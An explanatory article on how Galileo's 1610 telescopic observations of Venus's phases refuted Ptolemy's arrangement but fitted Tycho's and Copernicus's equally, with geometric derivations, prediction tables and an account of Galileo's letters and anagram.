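# The phases of Venus in 1610: how they refuted Ptolemy and left Tycho standing

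## Which arrangements of the planets were on offer before the telescope?

The phases of Venus are the changes in the shape of its sunlit part as seen from Earth, from a thin crescent through a half disk to a nearly full one. They are too small to see with the naked eye. Galileo Galilei tracked them through a telescope in the last months of 1610, and they became the best-known evidence against the astronomy of Claudius Ptolemy, who in the second century had placed the Earth at rest at the center of the universe with every planet circling it. The phases fitted equally well with the system of Nicolaus Copernicus, in which the Earth and the planets circle the Sun, and that of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a resting Earth.

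All these systems had to account for the fact, visible without a telescope, that Venus never strays more than about 47 degrees from the Sun. Astronomers call the angle in the sky between a planet and the Sun its elongation. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn reach every elongation up to 180 degrees, where they stand opposite the Sun and shine at midnight. Venus moves out to the east of the Sun as the evening star, back past the Sun and out to the west as the morning star, then returns, all in about nineteen months. When Venus lines up with the Sun, it is in conjunction. The conjunction is inferior if Venus is nearer to the Earth than the Sun is, and superior if it is farther. Before the telescope, nobody could tell by looking which kind was occurring, because the planet disappears in the Sun's glare.

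### Ptolemy's two circles

Ptolemy's *Almagest*, the standard treatise on mathematical astronomy until the sixteenth century, accounts for the motion of Venus with two circles. The larger circle, the deferent, runs around the Earth. Venus travels around the smaller one, the epicycle, whose centre moves along the deferent. Ptolemy kept this centre aligned with the mean Sun, an imaginary point that goes round the zodiac once a year at constant speed (the real Sun runs up to about two degrees ahead of it or behind). Venus can therefore never appear farther from the Sun in the sky than the epicycle allows. Museo Galileo's *Phases of Venus* places the epicycle between the Earth and the Sun.

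Venus's greatest elongation, its largest angle from the Sun, depends on the ratio of the epicycle's radius r to the deferent's radius R. Venus reaches it when the line of sight from the Earth just touches the epicycle. That line, the epicycle's radius at the touching point and the line from the Earth to the epicycle's centre then form a right triangle, so the sine of the greatest elongation is r/R. A ratio of 0.72 gives 46 degrees. Ptolemy also set the Earth slightly to one side of the deferent's centre, so the greatest elongation varies by a degree or so and can reach the observed 47.

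Doubling the size of both circles doesn't change the direction of any line of sight from the Earth, so every predicted position stays the same. Observations of where Venus stands in the sky therefore fix the ratio r/R but not how far away Venus is.

An astronomer who has only positions cannot tell whether Venus's epicycle lies below the Sun, above it or around it, "below" being the astronomers' word for nearer to the Earth. Venus's distance from the Earth ranges from R − r, or 0.28R, to R + r, or 1.72R. Let D be the Sun's distance. If R is less than about 0.58D, the whole epicycle lies below the Sun. If R is more than about 3.6D, the whole epicycle lies above it. At any value in between, the epicycle goes round the Sun, and at R = D the Sun is at its centre, or very near it, because the real Sun and the mean Sun differ slightly.

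### Distances from nested spheres

Ptolemy chose among them in a later book, the *Planetary Hypotheses*, with an argument about how the heavens fit together. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 15* (2025) lists its three assumptions. The first is that the order of the bodies, going outward, is Moon, Mercury, Venus, Sun, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn. The second is that the models of the *Almagest* give the ratio of each body's least distance to its greatest. The third is that the bodies move within nested spheres, shells that each begin exactly where the one below ends.

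From there, the calculation is a chain of multiplications. In the *Almagest*, as Carman recounts, Ptolemy had put the Moon's greatest distance at 64 1/6 Earth radii and then used two lunar eclipses to find a distance of 1,210 Earth radii for the Sun. Mercury's shell begins where the Moon's ends, at 64. Ptolemy took Mercury's greatest distance to be 88/34 of its least, so its shell ends at 166. Venus's shell begins there and, with a ratio of 104 to 16, ends at 1,079. The Sun's shell, which Ptolemy had placed independently, from the eclipses, begins at 1,160. Mercury and Venus therefore very nearly fill the space between the Moon and the Sun, which looked like confirmation that they belong there.

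The fit was a coincidence. The Sun is about 23,500 Earth radii away, nearly twenty times as far as Ptolemy thought, and the true gap between the Moon and the Sun could hold the shells of Mercury and Venus many times over. Ptolemy himself considered such reasoning less certain than geometry. Hullmeine (2024), in *Ptolemy's Cosmology in Greek and Arabic*, points out that Ptolemy held in the *Almagest* that only mathematics gives certain knowledge and that physics gives only conjecture, and that he drew on natural philosophy to work out the planets' distances.

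The ban on overlapping spheres matters most for what came later, because it rules out a Venus that circles the Sun. Such a Venus would sometimes be nearer to Earth than the Sun and sometimes farther, so its shell would overlap the Sun's. Nested spheres require Venus to stay either below the Sun or above it, and Ptolemy put it below. In his system, every conjunction of Venus is therefore an inferior one, with Venus between Earth and the Sun.

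### The quarrel over the order

Ptolemy's order of the planets was an assumption in the calculation, and astronomers disagreed about it. Their usual rule was that the slower a body goes round the zodiac, the farther away it is. This makes Saturn, which takes thirty years, the farthest and the Moon, which takes a month, the nearest. The rule doesn't settle the order of the Sun, Venus and Mercury, because the two planets always stay near the Sun in the sky and so all three take a year on average.

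Copernicus, in *On the Revolutions* (1543), surveyed earlier views on whether Venus and Mercury lay above or below the Sun. Plato's followers placed both above it, while Ptolemy and many later astronomers placed both below. Al-Bitruji, a twelfth-century astronomer from Muslim Spain, placed Venus above and Mercury below. Rosen (1965), in *Copernicus on the Phases and the Light of the Planets*, stresses that they all had the Earth at rest in the centre. They were not debating whether Venus might circle the Sun.

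The Platonists had one argument from the planets' light, which depended on whether Venus is a dark body like the Moon, and another from eclipses. If Venus and Mercury passed below the Sun, they should sometimes cross its face and block part of its light, but no one had seen this happen. The other side replied that the planets usually pass a little north or south of the solar disk. Al-Battani, an astronomer of around 900, added that the Sun's diameter is ten times that of Venus, so even a direct crossing would hide only a hundredth of the disk. Ibn Rushd, the philosopher known in Latin as Averroes, reported a blackish spot on the Sun when Mercury was in conjunction with it according to the tables. Mercury is much too small to be seen against the Sun without a telescope, so he had probably seen a sunspot.

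Another argument for placing Mercury and Venus below the Sun was that their shells almost exactly filled the space between the Moon and the Sun. Copernicus gives this argument with slightly different numbers from Ptolemy's. The gap between the Moon's greatest distance and the Sun's least is 1,096 Earth radii, of which Mercury's shell takes up 177½ and Venus's 910, leaving about eight. Copernicus thought the argument weak and asked what filled Venus's epicycle, which on these figures was far bigger than the space needed for the Earth, the air, the Moon and Mercury together. Ptolemy had also argued that the Sun forms a natural boundary between the planets that reach every elongation and those that do not. Copernicus answered that the Moon reaches every elongation too, though everyone placed it below the Sun.

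The philosopher Pico della Mirandola mocked astrologers for not being able to establish the order of the planets they claimed to read. He did so in a book against astrology that his nephew published in 1496, two years after Pico's death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the historian Robert Westman has conjectured that this passage helped set Copernicus to work. Copernicus did treat the uncertain order of Venus and Mercury as a real defect. He wrote that either the Earth is not the centre that orders the planets, or there is no principle behind their order.

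### Circles around the Sun

An old alternative gave a better reason why Venus stays close to the Sun in the sky. Martianus Capella, a Latin encyclopaedist of late antiquity, had Venus and Mercury circle the Sun, while the Sun and the other planets circle the Earth. In this Capellan system (which the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli later called Egyptian), Venus stays within 47 degrees of the Sun because it orbits the Sun, whereas Ptolemy had to stipulate that the centre of Venus's epicycle keeps pace with the Sun. In terms of the two circles, the Capellan system is the case R = D, so its positions for Venus can match Ptolemy's while its distances differ.

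Copernicus started from Capella's idea and extended it to Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. These planets are closest to the Earth when they are opposite the Sun and farthest away when they are near it in the sky, as they would be if they circled the Sun on paths that enclose the Earth. Nothing in the argument up to this point requires the Earth to move. Copernicus then placed the Earth and its Moon in the gap between the paths of Venus and Mars and had them circle the Sun once a year.

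In the Copernican system, the Sun rests near the centre and the periods lengthen steadily outward: 80 days for Mercury, nine months for Venus (modern values are 88 days and seven and a half months), a year for the Earth, two years for Mars, twelve for Jupiter and thirty for Saturn. Venus stays close to the Sun in the sky because we watch its smaller orbit from outside. Its distance is also no longer a free choice. Ptolemy's ratio of 0.72 is now the radius of Venus's orbit divided by the Earth's, and the corresponding ratios for the other planets set the sizes of their orbits on the same scale. Copernicus valued this, and wrote in his preface that no part of the arrangement could be shifted without disrupting the rest.

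In his unsigned foreword to Copernicus's book, Andreas Osiander raised a naked-eye objection to the epicycle of Venus. He said it would make the planet look more than four times as wide at its nearest as at its farthest, and that the experience of every age refutes this. (The ratio 0.72 makes it about six times.) But the proportion between greatest and least distance is the same whether Venus moves on an epicycle below the Sun or circles the Sun itself, so the objection, if sound, also counted against Copernicus.

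Tycho Brahe published his own system in 1588. In it, the Moon, the Sun and the stars circle a resting Earth, and all five planets circle the Sun. Historians now call any system with a central Earth and some or all of the planets circling the Sun geoheliocentric, a term that also covers the Capellan system. Tycho may have owed part of the idea to Paul Wittich, a Silesian mathematician who stayed with him in 1580 at his observatory on the island of Hven. Wittich had drawn a version of the Capellan system in which the sphere of Mars lies wholly outside the Sun's, so solid spheres could still carry the planets. In Tycho's system, Mars circles the Sun at the distance that Copernicus's proportions require, so it sometimes comes nearer to the Earth than the Sun does, and its path crosses the Sun's. Solid spheres cannot pass through each other, so Tycho concluded that there were none. His measurements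 of Mars in 1582 and 1583 had given him no evidence that it came so close, but the effect he was looking for was too small for any instrument of the time to detect.

Tycho admired Copernicus's mathematics but could not accept a moving Earth, which he called a "hulking, lazy body". His objection was reasonable under the physics of his day, in which heavy earthly matter came to rest when nothing pushed it, while the heavens were made of some light substance that naturally moved in circles. He also took seriously the passages of Scripture that describe the Earth as resting.

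Tycho's strongest argument concerned the stars. If the Earth travels round the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, an effect called annual parallax, but no one could detect it. Copernicans replied that the stars are too far away for the shift to be visible. Tycho reckoned that they would then have to be some 700 times as far away as Saturn is from the Sun. A typical star looked about one minute of arc wide, a sixtieth of a degree, and an object that looks this wide at that distance is as big across as the Earth's orbit. The bright stars would be larger still. The apparent widths later turned out to be an illusion produced by the eye, the atmosphere and the optics of small points of light, but nobody knew this in 1588, and the argument was sound given the measurements available.

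Tycho's system is geometrically the same as that of Copernicus, but with the Earth held still, so at any moment both systems place the Sun, the Earth and the planets in the same positions relative to one another. In Ptolemy's system, by contrast, Venus can appear at the same point in the sky as in Tycho's but be at a different distance from the Earth.

### Did better predictions pick a winner?

Tycho checked how accurately tables based on Copernicus and Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions. On 1 May 1564, at seventeen, he compared the observed positions of four planets with printed ephemerides, which list predicted positions for each day. Johannes Stadius had computed his ephemerides from tables based on Copernicus, and Giovanni Battista Carello had computed his from tables based on Ptolemy. An essay in the journal Inference collects this comparison and later ones from Tycho's notebooks.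 The longitudes below are in degrees within a sign of the zodiac. Each sign spans 30°, so a prediction of 27° for an observed 0° falls at the end of the previous sign.

| Planet | Observed | Stadius (Copernican) | Shortfall | Carello (Ptolemaic) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 25° | 22°54′ | 2°6′ | 24°3′ | 0°57′ |
| Mars | 14° | 12°52′ | 1°8′ | 11°20′ | 2°40′ |
| Jupiter | 3° | 1°30′ | 1°30′ | 0°50′ | 2°10′ |
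| Saturn | 0° | 27°36′ | 2°24′ | 29°53′ | 0°7′ |

Each side was more accurate for two planets, and Ptolemy was more accurate for Venus. Most of the errors exceed a degree, twice the width of the full Moon. (The essay gives the first shortfall as 3°6′, a subtraction mistake.)

The record over Tycho's whole career is more mixed. For the longitudes of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, Copernicus's predictions were better in 116 of 148 comparisons. For their latitudes (their distances north or south of the Sun's path), Ptolemy's were better in 84 of 132. Ptolemy's were also better for Venus, in 19 of 30 longitudes and 20 of 26 latitudes. The essay in Inference concludes that Copernicus was superior on balance and that astronomers had a purely observational reason to prefer him. It disagrees with historians such as Thomas Kuhn, who came to think that Copernicus had scarcely improved on Ptolemy.

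The counts support the essay on the outer planets' longitudes, but they are a poor guide to which body stands still. Both sets of tables could be badly wrong. In mid-August 1593, for example, the Ptolemaic position for Mars was about five degrees ahead of the planet and the Copernican one about four degrees behind. Much of the error came from the particular numbers and combinations of circles that each astronomer had chosen, and better choices would have improved either system without changing whether the Earth moved. Accuracy could not decide between Copernicus and Tycho even in principle, because an astronomer could keep all of Copernicus's numbers, hold the Earth at rest, and predict the same positions for the planets.

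## What phases does each arrangement predict?

The shape of Venus's lit part, combined with its position in the sky, gives its distance from the Earth relative to the Sun's. Position alone is not enough. The Sun, Venus and the Earth form a triangle in which the elongation is the angle at the Earth and the shape gives the angle at Venus. These two angles determine the triangle's proportions. Ptolemy and Copernicus can therefore predict different shapes for Venus at the same point in the sky, because they place it at different distances.

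All the predictions assume that Venus is a ball that shines only by reflecting sunlight, as the Moon does. The author worked out any proofs and numbers given without a named source, assuming circular paths in a single plane.

### From the triangle to the shape

The Sun lights the half of Venus that faces it, and we see the half that faces the Earth. The overlap between these halves depends on the phase angle a, the angle at Venus between the directions to the Sun and the Earth. At 0° the Sun and the Earth lie in the same direction from Venus, so the halves coincide and Venus looks full. At 180° Venus is between the Sun and the Earth, and its dark half faces us.

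The illuminated fraction k is the share of the visible disk that is lit. To find it, take the disk's radius as 1. The boundary between day and night on Venus is a circle round the middle of the ball. We see it at a slant, as half of an ellipse whose long half-axis is 1 and whose short half-axis is cos a. The lit area is half the disk, π/2, plus half the ellipse, (π/2) cos a. When a exceeds 90° the cosine is negative, and the half-ellipse takes a bite out of the half disk instead of adding to it. Dividing by the area of the whole disk, π, gives

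k = (1 + cos a)/2.

A phase angle of 60° therefore means that Venus is 75% lit, 90° that it is half-lit and 120° that it is 25% lit.

The phase angle follows from the three sides of the triangle. Let s be the distance from Venus to the Sun, d the distance from Venus to the Earth, and D, as before, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. By the law of cosines,

cos a = (s² + d² − D²)/(2sd).

The illuminated fraction of a planet depends only on these three distances. *Illum* (2018), pkg.go.dev's documentation of a software routine that calculates this fraction, lists no other inputs.

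An observer has to work back from the shape to the triangle. The reference site the-moon.us gives the inverted formula for the phase angle, a = arccos(2k − 1), where k is the lit fraction, with the caution that a fraction estimated by eye yields only an estimate of the angle. The phase angle and the elongation e then give the distance of Venus, d, relative to that of the Sun, D, by the law of sines, d/D = sin(a + e)/sin a. If Venus is 80% lit at 36° from the Sun, a is 53° and Venus must be 1.25 times as far away as the Sun. This result doesn't depend on any theory of how Venus moves.

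### The half-lit circle

Venus is exactly half-lit when the triangle has a right angle at Venus. By a theorem of elementary geometry usually credited to Thales, this happens when Venus lies on the circle whose diameter is the line from the Earth to the Sun. Let m be the distance of Venus from the centre of that circle. Then s² + d² = 2m² + D²/2, and the formula for the phase angle becomes

cos a = (m² − D²/4)/(sd).

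Inside the circle, m is less than D/2, the cosine is negative and Venus is horned. Outside it, Venus is gibbous, meaning between half and full. A line of sight at an angle e from the Sun leaves the circle at the distance D cos e, so Venus is horned if it is nearer than D cos e and gibbous if it is farther.

Aristarchus of Samos used the same right angle in the third century BC to compare the distances of the Sun and the Moon. Norton (2018), in *The Use of Hypotheses in Determining Distances in Our Planetary System*, recounts that Aristarchus put the half-lit Moon 87° from the Sun and concluded that the Sun is 18 to 20 times as far away as the Moon. The true angle is about 89°50′ and the true ratio about 389. The method is correct, but when the angle is this close to 90°, a small error in it greatly changes the result. The error matters less for Venus. If Venus is half-lit at 46° from the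 Sun, an error of one degree changes its calculated distance by about 2%.

The Moon is always nearer than the Sun, yet it becomes full every month. In *Why Can't Venus be Fully Lit by the Sun in the Ptolemaic System?*, a reader asks the astronomer Mangum (2015) why Ptolemy's Venus would not also be full on the far side of its path. Mangum replies that this Venus is always between us and the Sun, so we always see some of its night side. That explains why it is never full, but does not rule out a gibbous Venus. At 45° from the Sun, a planet at 0.9 of the Sun's distance would be outside the half-lit circle, and therefore gibbous, although it is nearer than the Sun. Ruling out every gibbous shape requires a proof that covers the whole epicycle.

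### An epicycle below the Sun, or above it

The centre of Ptolemy's epicycle lies on the line from the Earth to the Sun, at distance R from the Earth, if we ignore for now the small difference between the mean Sun and the real one. The epicycle has radius r, so it cuts this line at distances R − r and R + r from the Earth. The half-lit circle cuts the line at the Earth, at distance 0, and at the Sun, at distance D.

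If the epicycle is wholly below the Sun, R + r is less than D. R − r is more than 0 because the Earth is outside the epicycle. The greatest distance from the centre of the half-lit circle to any point on the epicycle is r plus the distance between the two centres. This equals R + r − D/2 if R is more than D/2, and D/2 − (R − r) otherwise. In either case the distance is less than D/2, the radius of the half-lit circle, so the entire epicycle lies inside that circle and Venus is always less than half-lit.

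Now suppose that the epicycle is wholly above the Sun, so that R − r is more than D. Venus is then always farther from the Earth than D. No point on the half-lit circle is that far away, because D is the circle's diameter, so the whole epicycle lies outside the circle. Venus is therefore always more than half-lit, wherever it is in the sky.

Galileo gave a version of both results in his 1632 *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems*, a conversation among three friends. Simplicio, who defends Aristotle, has to draw the path of Venus for himself. He reasons that Venus cannot go round the Earth, because it would then sometimes stand opposite the Sun. It cannot lie below the Sun, because it would be sickle-shaped at both conjunctions, and it cannot lie beyond the Sun, because it would always look round and never horned. His shapes are slightly inaccurate, but the errors don't affect his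 conclusion. A Venus below the Sun would be dark at the conjunctions themselves and sickle-shaped shortly before and after, and a Venus beyond the Sun could look gibbous.

Ptolemy's own distances, 166 to 1,079 Earth radii for Venus and a mean of 1,210 for the Sun, show how far from half-lit his Venus would stay. If a single circle covers Venus's range, its centre is at 622.5 Earth radii and its radius is 456.5. At greatest elongation, Venus is then 423 Earth radii away and 29% lit. It is widest on the far side of the epicycle, about 34° from the Sun, where d is 808 and s is 707:

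cos a = (707² + 808² − 1,210²)/(2 × 707 × 808) = −0.27, so k = 0.36.

In Ptolemy's arrangement, Venus is never more than about 36% lit when the Sun is at its mean distance. Museo Galileo describes the best view as a slender sickle, which suggests a thinner crescent than these distances imply.

Small changes to the model still leave Venus less than half lit. With the Sun at its nearest, 1,160 Earth radii, the maximum lit fraction rises to 39%. With the Sun at its farthest, which Norton gives as 1,260, it falls to 34%. The gap between the real Sun and the mean Sun can add two or three percentage points. Ptolemy's rounding has a larger effect. Carman (2009) calculates in *Rounding numbers* that without it, the greatest distance of Venus would have been 1,189 Earth radii, not 1,079. If the ratio of greatest to least distance stays at 104 to 16 and the Sun stays at 1,210, Venus would then be at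 most 44% lit.

If Ptolemy had placed Venus just beyond the Sun instead, the same ratio would have given it a shell from 1,260 to 8,190 Earth radii. With the Sun at 1,210 Earth radii, Venus would always be at least about 71% lit, and it would be 97% lit at greatest elongation.

Mars, Jupiter and Saturn offer no comparable test because they are always more than half-lit in both systems. Ptolemy places them above the Sun, and in Copernicus's system their orbits enclose the whole half-lit circle. Astronomy (2017), a magazine for amateur observers, gives a maximum phase angle of 11.1° for Jupiter and 6.0° for Saturn, so by the formula they are always at least 99.1% and 99.7% lit. Mars becomes slightly gibbous in both systems, falling to about 88% lit in Copernicus's and about 97% with Ptolemy's distances. Mercury's phases would distinguish the two systems as those of Venus do, but they are harder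 to see because Mercury is smaller and stays closer to the Sun.

### Venus on a circle around the Sun

Venus's path around the Sun has a radius of 0.723 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The table covers the half of Venus's 584-day cycle from superior conjunction, on the far side of the Sun, to inferior conjunction, on the near side. The other half repeats the same shapes in reverse order.

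| Days before inferior conjunction | Elongation | Distance from Earth (Sun = 1) | Apparent diameter (smallest = 1) | Lit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 292 | 0° | 1.723 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 219 | 19° | 1.595 | 1.1 | 95% |
| 146 | 36° | 1.234 | 1.4 | 79% |
| 71 | 46° | 0.691 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 32 | 38° | 0.405 | 4.3 | 23% |
| 16 | 24° | 0.314 | 5.5 | 8% |
| 0 | 0° | 0.277 | 6.2 | 0% |

Venus is exactly half-lit at greatest elongation. The line of sight meets the radius of its circle at a right angle there, as in Ptolemy's model, but here that radius runs to the Sun. The change is also lopsided in time. Venus is gibbous for about 442 days of the cycle and horned for only 142, since the half-lit point comes late on the way in. (The real path is tilted by about three degrees, so Venus usually passes a little north or south of the Sun at inferior conjunction and can keep a hairline crescent of about 1%.)

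The Sun-centred and Ptolemaic arrangements predict different phases for Venus at the same elongation. In each, Venus can be in two places when it appears 37° from the Sun, one on the far side of its circle and one on the near side. In the Sun-centred arrangement, Venus is 78% lit at the far place and 22% lit at the near one. With Ptolemy's distances, the figures are 36% and 15%. The far side gives the better test, because Venus would be gibbous there in the Sun-centred arrangement and a crescent in Ptolemy's.

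Apparent diameter is inversely proportional to distance, so in the Sun-centred case it grows by a factor of 1.723/0.277, or about 6.2. The disk's area grows by the square of this, about 39. These figures match those in the *Dialogue*, where Simplicio accepts that Venus looks about forty times as large at one time as at another, and Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, says that it is six times as far away at its farthest as at its closest.

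The changes in Venus's size would fit Ptolemy's system nearly as well. His ratio of 104 to 16 between the planet's greatest and least distances makes its diameter grow 6.5-fold and its area 42-fold. Observers who could see Venus's changing size but not its shape could not have told the two systems apart. The systems differ in which shape accompanies which size. If Venus circles the Sun, its disk is full when smallest and dark when largest. If it moves on an epicycle below the Sun, the disk is dark at both sizes, and if the epicycle is above the Sun, the disk is full at both.

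The phases also resolve Osiander's objection that nobody had seen Venus grow as much as its epicycle required. The naked eye can detect Venus's brightness but not the width of its disk, and the disk is largest when little of it is lit. Between superior conjunction and an 8% crescent, the area of the whole disk grows about thirtyfold, but the lit area varies only about fourfold. Anyone who thought Venus shone by its own light could not use this explanation.

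### Sliding the epicycle past the Sun

The observed positions of Venus do not determine how far its epicycle is from Earth, and Ptolemy knew he had little other evidence for the distance. In Hullmeine's translation of the *Planetary Hypotheses*, he asks whether the five planets are all above the Sun, all below it or divided between the two, and admits he cannot say with certainty. He does not list an epicycle with the Sun inside it as a possibility.

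The phases let an observer measure this free distance. In the table, r/R stays at 0.723 and only the distance of the epicycle's centre changes.

| Centre of epicycle (Sun's distance = 1) | Where the Sun is | Lit over a whole cycle | Lit at greatest elongation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above the epicycle | 0 to 34% | 28% |
| 0.8 | inside it, off centre | 0 to 100% | 41% |
| 1 | at its centre | 0 to 100% | 50% |
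| 1.5 | inside it, off centre | 0 to 100% | 72% |
| 4 | below the epicycle | 80 to 100% | 97% |

If the Sun is inside the epicycle, the nearest point of the epicycle lies between the Earth and the Sun, where Venus is dark, and the farthest lies beyond the Sun, where Venus is full. Venus must pass through every shape in between. If the Sun is outside the epicycle, the two proofs above rule out either the gibbous shapes or the horned ones. Seeing both a horned and a gibbous Venus therefore shows that Venus's path encloses the Sun.

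To place the Sun at the centre of Venus's epicycle, an observer must also see the planet's shape at greatest elongation. At that point, the line of sight to Venus is perpendicular to the line from Venus to the epicycle's centre. If the centre is nearer than the Sun, the angle at Venus between the Earth and the Sun is obtuse, and Venus appears as a crescent. If the centre is farther than the Sun, the angle is acute and Venus appears gibbous. Venus appears exactly half-lit only if the centre is at the Sun's distance.

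This second observation is much less exact than the first. If the centre of Venus's path were at 0.9 of the Sun's distance, Venus would be 45% lit at greatest elongation, and an observer with a poor telescope could easily mistake that for half. Rough sketches can show that Venus's path goes round the Sun and that the Sun is somewhere near the middle, but not that it is exactly at the centre.

An astronomer who placed the centre of Venus's epicycle at the Sun's distance would keep Ptolemy's positions for Venus in the sky and predict every phase, but would have to give up the nested spheres.

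### One triangle for Tycho and Copernicus

*Venus Phases in Ptolemaic and Copernican systems*, a teaching page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, notes that the phases fit Tycho's system as well as Copernicus's. The two systems predict exactly the same phases.

Tycho's system predicts the same phases of Venus as Copernicus's if the two have the same proportions. In Copernicus's system, the Sun rests at the origin, and at a given moment the Earth is at position **x** and Venus at **y**. Subtracting **x** from every position gives Tycho's system, in which the Earth rests at the origin, the Sun is at −**x** and Venus is at **y** − **x**. The line from the Sun to Venus is still **y**, because (**y** − **x**) − (−**x**) = **y**. The line from the Earth to Venus is still **y** − **x**, and the distance between the Earth and the Sun is also unchanged. All three sides of the triangle are therefore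 the same, so Venus has the same phase angle, illuminated fraction, elongation and apparent size in both systems.

At greatest elongation, the Copernican and Tychonic arrangements both predict a half-lit Venus. With the Earth-Sun distance as the unit, the Copernican arrangement has the Sun at (0, 0), the Earth at (1, 0) and Venus at (0.523, 0.500). Tycho's has the Earth at (0, 0), the Sun at (−1, 0) and Venus at (−0.477, 0.500). Venus is 0.723 from the Sun and 0.691 from the Earth in both, so its phase is the same.

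The subtraction works at every moment and for orbits of any shape, including circles, Ptolemaic combinations of circles, and the ellipses that Johannes Kepler introduced in 1609. A sharper telescope doesn't help distinguish the Copernican and Tychonic systems, because they predict exactly the same phases for Venus. Capella's arrangement predicts these phases too. The equivalence doesn't extend to the stars, because Tycho did not make them share the Sun's yearly motion, so astronomers could still use annual parallax to tell the two systems apart.

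Galileo's *Dialogue* has the same gap in its argument. Once Simplicio has drawn all the planets around the Sun, Salviati tells him that he has arranged them as Copernicus did, but that they must still decide which body is at rest, which has the yearly motion and which the daily one. Salviati puts the Sun at rest because this seems most reasonable for the body at the centre of the planets' circles. He does not base that choice on the shapes of Venus, which had fixed its place in the drawing.

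The table sets out the predictions, with conjunctions idealised as perfect alignments.

| Arrangement | Lit over a whole cycle | Lit at greatest elongation | Largest disk | Smallest disk | Growth in diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy: Venus always below the Sun, 166 to 1,079 Earth radii | 0 to 36% | 29% | dark | dark | 6.5-fold |
| Venus always above the Sun, 1,260 to 8,190 Earth radii | 71 to 100% | 97% | full | full | 6.5-fold |
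| Epicycle around the Sun, with its centre at 0.8 of the Sun's distance | 0 to 100% | 41% | dark | full | 6.2-fold |
| Capella: Venus and Mercury circle the Sun, which circles the Earth | 0 to 100% | 50% | dark | full | 6.2-fold |
| Tycho: all five planets circle the Sun, which circles the Earth | 0 to 100% | 50% | dark | full | 6.2-fold |
| Copernicus: the Earth and the planets circle the Sun | 0 to 100% | 50% | dark | full | 6.2-fold |

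## What did Galileo see, and when?

Galileo's account of the phases comes from a few letters he wrote between 11 December 1610 and 1 January 1611. In them he said he had observed Venus for three months, but historians disagree about whether he really did so for the first two.

### The letters

Benedetto Castelli, a former pupil whom Galileo had won over to Copernicus, wrote to him on 5 December 1610. Castelli reasoned that if Copernicus was right, Venus at equal distances from the Sun must sometimes have horns and sometimes not, depending on which side of the Sun it is on. In Rosen's translation, he adds that nobody could check this in earlier centuries because Venus looks so small, and he asks whether Galileo has checked.

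Six days later Galileo wrote from Florence to Giuliano de' Medici, the Tuscan ambassador in Prague, who passed his news on to Johannes Kepler. Galileo said he had made an observation that would decide great controversies in astronomy and gave a strong argument for Copernicus. He hid the observation in a Latin anagram, *Haec immatura a me iam frustra leguntur*, roughly "in vain I now gather these unripe things", with the letters o and y left over. All 35 letters rearrange into *Cynthiae figuras aemulatur mater amorum*, "the mother of loves imitates the shapes of Cynthia", where the mother of loves is Venus and Cynthia is the Moon.

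An anagram let an astronomer register a discovery before he was ready to explain it. Rivals could learn nothing from it, and he could later publish the solution to prove what he had claimed and when. If the discovery turned out to be a mistake, he could keep the solution to himself. Galileo had used an anagram for his Saturn discovery earlier in 1610, and Kepler had wrongly unscrambled it into a greeting to twin companions of Mars. Kepler also failed to solve the Venus anagram, according to *Galileo's telescope* (2008), a page from IMSS, the history of science museum in Florence.

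On 30 December Galileo answered Castelli and sent a nearly identical description to Christopher Clavius, the leading Jesuit astronomer, who did not accept Copernicus's system. Galileo told Castelli that he had begun to observe Venus about three months earlier, when it was round and quite small. It grew daily and stayed round until it was far from the Sun. Then it began to lose its round shape on the eastern side, and within a few days it was a semicircle. It kept that shape for many days, still growing, and was now starting to become a crescent.

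The rest of the description is a forecast. Galileo expected the horns to thin until Venus disappeared from the evening sky. It would return in the morning with thin horns pointing away from the Sun, fill out to a semicircle at its greatest distance from the Sun, then become round and stay round for many months. He had seen at most three months of a nineteen-month cycle. Short accounts often fail to separate what he saw from what he predicted. Museo Galileo, for instance, describes him watching a thin sickle widen into a full disk, the half of the cycle he was still predicting at the end of 1610.

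Galileo sent the solution of the anagram to Prague on 1 January 1611. (He dated the letter 1610, because the Florentine year began on 25 March.) He wrote that he was now entirely certain, and gave the same account as in his letter to Castelli, with two additions. He said he had started watching to see with his senses what his mind did not doubt, so he was claiming credit for the idea as well as the observation. He also said that Venus now looked about five times as wide as it had when it first appeared in the evening.

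Kepler printed Galileo's letters to Prague later in 1611, in the preface to his *Dioptrice*, a book on the optics of lenses. Galileo's own books first included the observations in 1613, with *Letters on Sunspots*. The University of Oxford's *The phases of Venus, 1610-23* states that they were unpublished until then, which is correct only for his own books. Galileo published a drawing of the phases in 1623, in *The Assayer*, his polemic about comets.

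### How Venus looked on those dates

The astronomy historian W. T. Peters calculated in 1984 that Venus was exactly half-lit on 18 December 1610. The figures below come from counting forward and back from that date, assuming circular paths. The last column uses Ptolemy's distances, with Venus at the same stage of its cycle. Diameters are in seconds of arc (1/3,600 of a degree).

| Date | What happened, or what Galileo described | Elongation | Diameter | Lit | Lit with Ptolemy's distances |
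|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 1610 | Round and small | 35° | 13″ | 80% | 36% |
| 1 November | Round and growing | 41° | 16″ | 70% | 35% |
| 13 November | Letter to Prague about Saturn | 43° | 17″ | 66% | 34% |
| 5 December | Castelli's letter | 46° | 21″ | 57% | 32% |
| 11 December | Anagram | 46° | 22″ | 54% | 31% |
| 18 December | Semicircle | 46° | 24″ | 50% | 30% |
| 30 December | Starting to become horned | 46° | 28″ | 43% | 27% |
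| 29 January 1611 | Thinning horns (forecast) | 35° | 44″ | 20% | 14% |

Galileo's description has the shapes in the right order and the horns appearing at the right time, but it is less accurate for the autumn. On 1 October the lit part of Venus was only four-fifths as wide as it was tall, and by 1 November seven-tenths, yet Galileo called the planet perfectly round until it neared its greatest apparent distance from the Sun.

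Galileo's telescope may explain why he took a gibbous Venus for a round one. He told the ambassador that Saturn's shape showed clearly only through an instrument that enlarged its area more than a thousandfold, or its width about 32 times. At 32 times magnification, Venus on 1 October would have looked less than a quarter as wide as the full Moon does to the naked eye. The lenses of the time also blurred the image, so a gibbous disk of that size could easily have looked round.

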